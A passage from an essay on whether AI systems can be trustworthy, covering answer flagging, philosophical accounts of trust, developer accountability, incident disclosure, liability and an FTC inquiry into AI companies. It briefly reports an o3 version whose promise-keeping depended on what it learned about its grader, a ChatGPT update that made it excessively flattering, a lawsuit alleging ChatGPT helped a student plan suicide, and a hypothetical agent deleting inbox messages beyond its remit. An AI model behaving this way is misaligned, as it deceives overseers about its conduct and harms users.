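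A chatbot can do the equivalent by abstaining or by marking the answers it is least sure of. Take the system in the earlier example that gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and suppose it flags 20 answers, including 3 of the wrong ones. Models' confidence can already separate right answers from wrong ones about this well on many factual questions. Of the flagged answers, 15% are wrong, more than the 10% error rate that kept users checking before. If users catch 60% of the errors in the flagged answers and 10% of the errors in the rest, 3 errors get through, compared with 4.5 without flags, and users have only 20 answers to check carefully.

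This works only if the model can recognise its likely errors and the developer flags answers sparingly. If a cautious developer flagged all 100 answers, the error rate among flagged answers would be 5% again, and users would have no more reason to check than before.

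## Can an AI system itself be trustworthy, or only the people who make it?

A chatbot's developer decides how cautious to make it, and the number of answers it flags depends on that decision. Someone who relies on the flags is therefore also relying on the developer's judgement. Some philosophers go further and argue that a machine can at most be reliable, and that only the people who make it can be trustworthy.

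Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Lee and See count any willingness to depend on something under uncertainty as trust. In that sense, people can trust a chatbot, and a good one can deserve it. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly.

### Reliance and good will

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will, and people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example of mere reliance was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

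*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that later philosophers often left out the middle of that phrase and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The omission matters for AI because it is easier to accept that a chatbot can't betray anyone than that it can't let anyone down.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this tradition to criticise the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Suppose a patient trusts a doctor to treat her. On Ryan's definition, five things are true:

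- She is confident that the doctor will do it.
- She believes the doctor is competent.
- She is vulnerable to what the doctor does.
- She may feel betrayed if the doctor fails her.
- She thinks the doctor acts out of good will or a sense of obligation towards her.

Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions, since passengers can have confidence in a self-driving car, think it competent and be vulnerable to its actions. But he argues that it can't meet the last two. In his view, AI can't act out of good will because that requires being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you, and AI feels nothing. He also argues that AI can't have obligations, because it can't appropriately be blamed for failing to meet them.

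Some theories drop the last two conditions and treat trust as a prediction that someone will perform. AI could be trusted in that sense, but Ryan replies that such a prediction is only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but few people would call him trustworthy.

The conclusion follows if one accepts the definition, but the employer example also suggests a use for the word "trustworthy" that doesn't require feelings. The employees care about his motive partly because it predicts what he would do if the sanctions disappeared. AI models can also differ in what their good behaviour depends on, so users have reason to ask about this whether or not a model has motives. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, whether a late version of o3 kept its promises depended largely on what it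 had learned about its grader, so a record of kept promises under one grader would have been a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

Ryan also has the practical worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and that it diverts responsibility from the companies that make it. Dorsch and Deroy's experiment gives some support to the first worry but not the second, because the word "trustworthy" made driving systems seem more caring but didn't detectably change how much people blamed them.

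If Ryan is right, regulators should write "reliable AI" in their guidelines and demand trustworthiness from companies, but developers would still need to do the same training and testing. Ryan's view matters more for deciding who is to blame when AI causes harm. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because nobody fully controls it. Ryan replies that, by that reasoning, a carmaker could disown a crash caused by its own software.

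### Values in the design

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) agree that AI systems have no motives or obligations, but they defend the term "trustworthy AI". Technical robustness is only one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the European guidelines, which also include privacy, fairness, human oversight and accountability. Developers affect these when they select training data, choose the categories into which a system sorts people, or accept a system nobody can explain because it is more accurate. A system's accuracy doesn't show whether those choices were good, so Zanotti and colleagues want a term that covers both the accuracy and the choices.

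They argue that trust in AI can share the main features of trust in people but have a different basis. In both cases, someone in a risky situation needs both reliability and an ethical guarantee. If a colleague holds a ladder for you, the guarantee is their moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. With AI, the guarantee comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight.

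But these guarantees differ, because your colleague can recognise the obligation in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas a system that treated people fairly in testing may not do so elsewhere. One of their main examples, a skin-cancer detector that works worse on dark skin, also has more to do with reliability than they suggest, since the detector is unfair because it is less reliable for some patients. Their better examples are about who answers for a wrong diagnosis and how far a doctor should follow a system that can't be explained, but those depend on the hospital and the developer as well as the software.

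If Zanotti and colleagues are right, a hospital shouldn't call such a system trustworthy until it has checked the error rate for each group of patients and decided who can overrule the system. Ryan could ask for the same checks and call them duties of the hospital and the developer. Zanotti and colleagues object that stretching "reliability" to cover ethics could make ethics look like a technical problem and so relieve people of responsibility, but calling software trustworthy because of its design carries much the same risk.

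### Trust as reliance without checking

Another approach, which Zanotti and colleagues attribute to Ferrario and colleagues, leaves out both motives and ethics. A doctor who starts using a diagnostic system forms beliefs about how well it works and updates them as she uses it and talks to colleagues. She trusts the system once she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about its abilities.

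Zanotti and colleagues doubt that a lack of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance, though they concede that this depends on how one understands trust to begin with. The definition is useful because it describes something researchers can observe. But it doesn't show whether the doctor was right to stop checking. People also stop checking because they are busy or bored.

In practice, trusting a system under this approach would mean deciding when to stop checking its results and when to start again. The doctor might be justified in stopping after a long run of confirmed correct results, but after a major update she would have to start counting again.

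*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes two further accounts that include the developers. In the first, trust in AI is really trust in the people who design it. In the second, trusting an AI system means giving it discretion, while its designers are responsible for meeting the user's expectations. The second account resembles Baier's view that trusting people with something usually gives them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, however good his intentions. An AI agent that deleted old messages when asked to tidy an inbox would make a similar mistake, and its user would have good reason to complain to the developer.

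### Why users depend on the developer

Even if a chatbot could be trustworthy in its own right, its users would have trouble finding out. They can't inspect its training. The developer knows more but profits from being trusted, so its assurances are weak evidence. Users' past experience can also become out of date after an update, such as the one in April 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Critics of the purely technical approach conclude that trust has to rest on people and institutions that others can hold to account.

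These premises describe the major chatbots well, though not every system. Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep the same version for years, and outside testers can learn a good deal about a model without seeing how its developer trained it. But most people use a product that a company controls and can change.

Duenser and Douglas (2023) argue in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that using AI involves both relying on the technology and trusting its supplier. In a summary of that paper (2024), they describe trusting the supplier as trusting developers not to exploit users' confidence. People often know the company better than the technology, so they may transfer their trust in a familiar brand to its new AI product. The brand then works as a presentation cue, but a company's success with phones or search engines is little evidence that its chatbot gives good medical advice.

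Other parties matter besides the developer. A patient whose doctor consults an AI system depends on the doctor, the system and the company that supplies it, and may never see the system's output. Duenser and Douglas also describe "procedural trust", which rests on rules and formal checks. It can lead people to use a product from a company they dislike if they accept the rules as legitimate. But Duenser and Douglas warn that AI developers face limited legal and professional accountability, which weakens this kind of trust.

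By Baier's standard, relying on a company that behaves well only because it fears regulators isn't trust either. The company is like Ryan's sexist employer. But Baier thought that trust and other kinds of reliance often go together. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. Users can't easily tell whether an AI company has good will towards them, but effective penalties would make this matter less.

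### What makes accountability useful

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they give it to the trustworthy. It is difficult to tell who is trustworthy because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are not. Opinion polls don't help much. In a British poll from 2007, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but this doesn't show whether a particular doctor is honest. Similarly, a chatbot's popularity wouldn't show that its users are right to trust it.

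O'Neill said that people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Accountability can give institutions a reason to behave well, by exposing and penalising bad conduct, and can help give non-experts evidence they can use. She thought that many accountability systems fail at one or both. School targets can distort the teaching they are meant to measure, and medical consent forms may protect doctors from liability while being incomprehensible to patients.

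Outside evaluations of AI models produce valuable evidence, but much of it is hard for ordinary users to apply. Few people choosing a chatbot would read the UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos 5, for example. Evaluations give developers a reason to improve only if bad results have consequences, such as lost sales or a delayed release.

Incident disclosure often depends on the company with the most to lose from it. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D, and concealing it costs C if it becomes public, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about money will disclose the incident if

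D < q × C, or C > D/q.

If one concealed incident in five becomes public, deterring concealment requires that a company lose more than five times as much when caught as it would have lost by disclosing. A company can also avoid knowing about incidents by not looking for them, so penalties for concealment work best alongside a duty to search. Even a company that searches can miss something, as Anthropic did in its first search of its test records.

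Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. In August 2025, the parents of a California student sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his suicide. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had expressed its sympathies and was reviewing the complaint. A court can examine one case closely, but only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the chatbot and sues. People harmed by slightly wrong medical advice may seldom find out. If one harm in ten led to full compensation and the rest to none, the company would pay a tenth of the cost.

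### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation could provide evidence that users and outside testers can't get. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents.

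In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies, according to a source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

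The FTC can use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told the public with what it knew. This comparison gives evidence about the company's honesty, which testing a model can't provide. But a demand for documents doesn't show that either company broke the law, and the public may learn little unless the agency publishes its findings or goes to court. Consumer protection law also deals mainly with unfair or deceptive conduct, so a company that honestly advertised a mediocre chatbot might face little legal risk.

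Investigations can also be slow. The FTC was already conducting a separate study of chatbots in September 2025, and Claims Journal noted that such studies can take years. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states were investigating OpenAI. The models people use may have changed several times before any of these investigations ends.

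### What accountability cannot supply

Defenders of the technical approach can reply that accountability mostly works after someone has been harmed, and can't replace reliability that nobody built into the model. A court can compensate a patient who took the wrong dose on a model's advice, but its ruling doesn't correct the model. The threat of a fine also can't make a developer do what no one yet knows how to do. If a model can't distinguish its right answers about drug doses from its wrong ones, and no one knows how to fix this, the developer may have to make it abstain more often or stop offering it for medical questions.

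Stopping an unsuitable use does prevent harm, though, and the prospect of a penalty can change what companies build. Ryan cites makers of self-driving cars, who accepted responsibility for their vehicles and adopted strict quality checks during testing. According to Axios, Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could change how it designs its models. These examples show that accountability can influence design, but not how much it improves reliability. O'Neill thought that research on whether accountability improves conduct would be far more useful, and far more difficult, than surveys of trust.

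The effect also depends on what courts and regulators accept as a defence. A company that fears lawsuits can spend money making its model more reliable, or it can add a warning to every answer, which is much cheaper. If the warning is enough to protect the company, liability may lead to more disclaimers without improving the answers.
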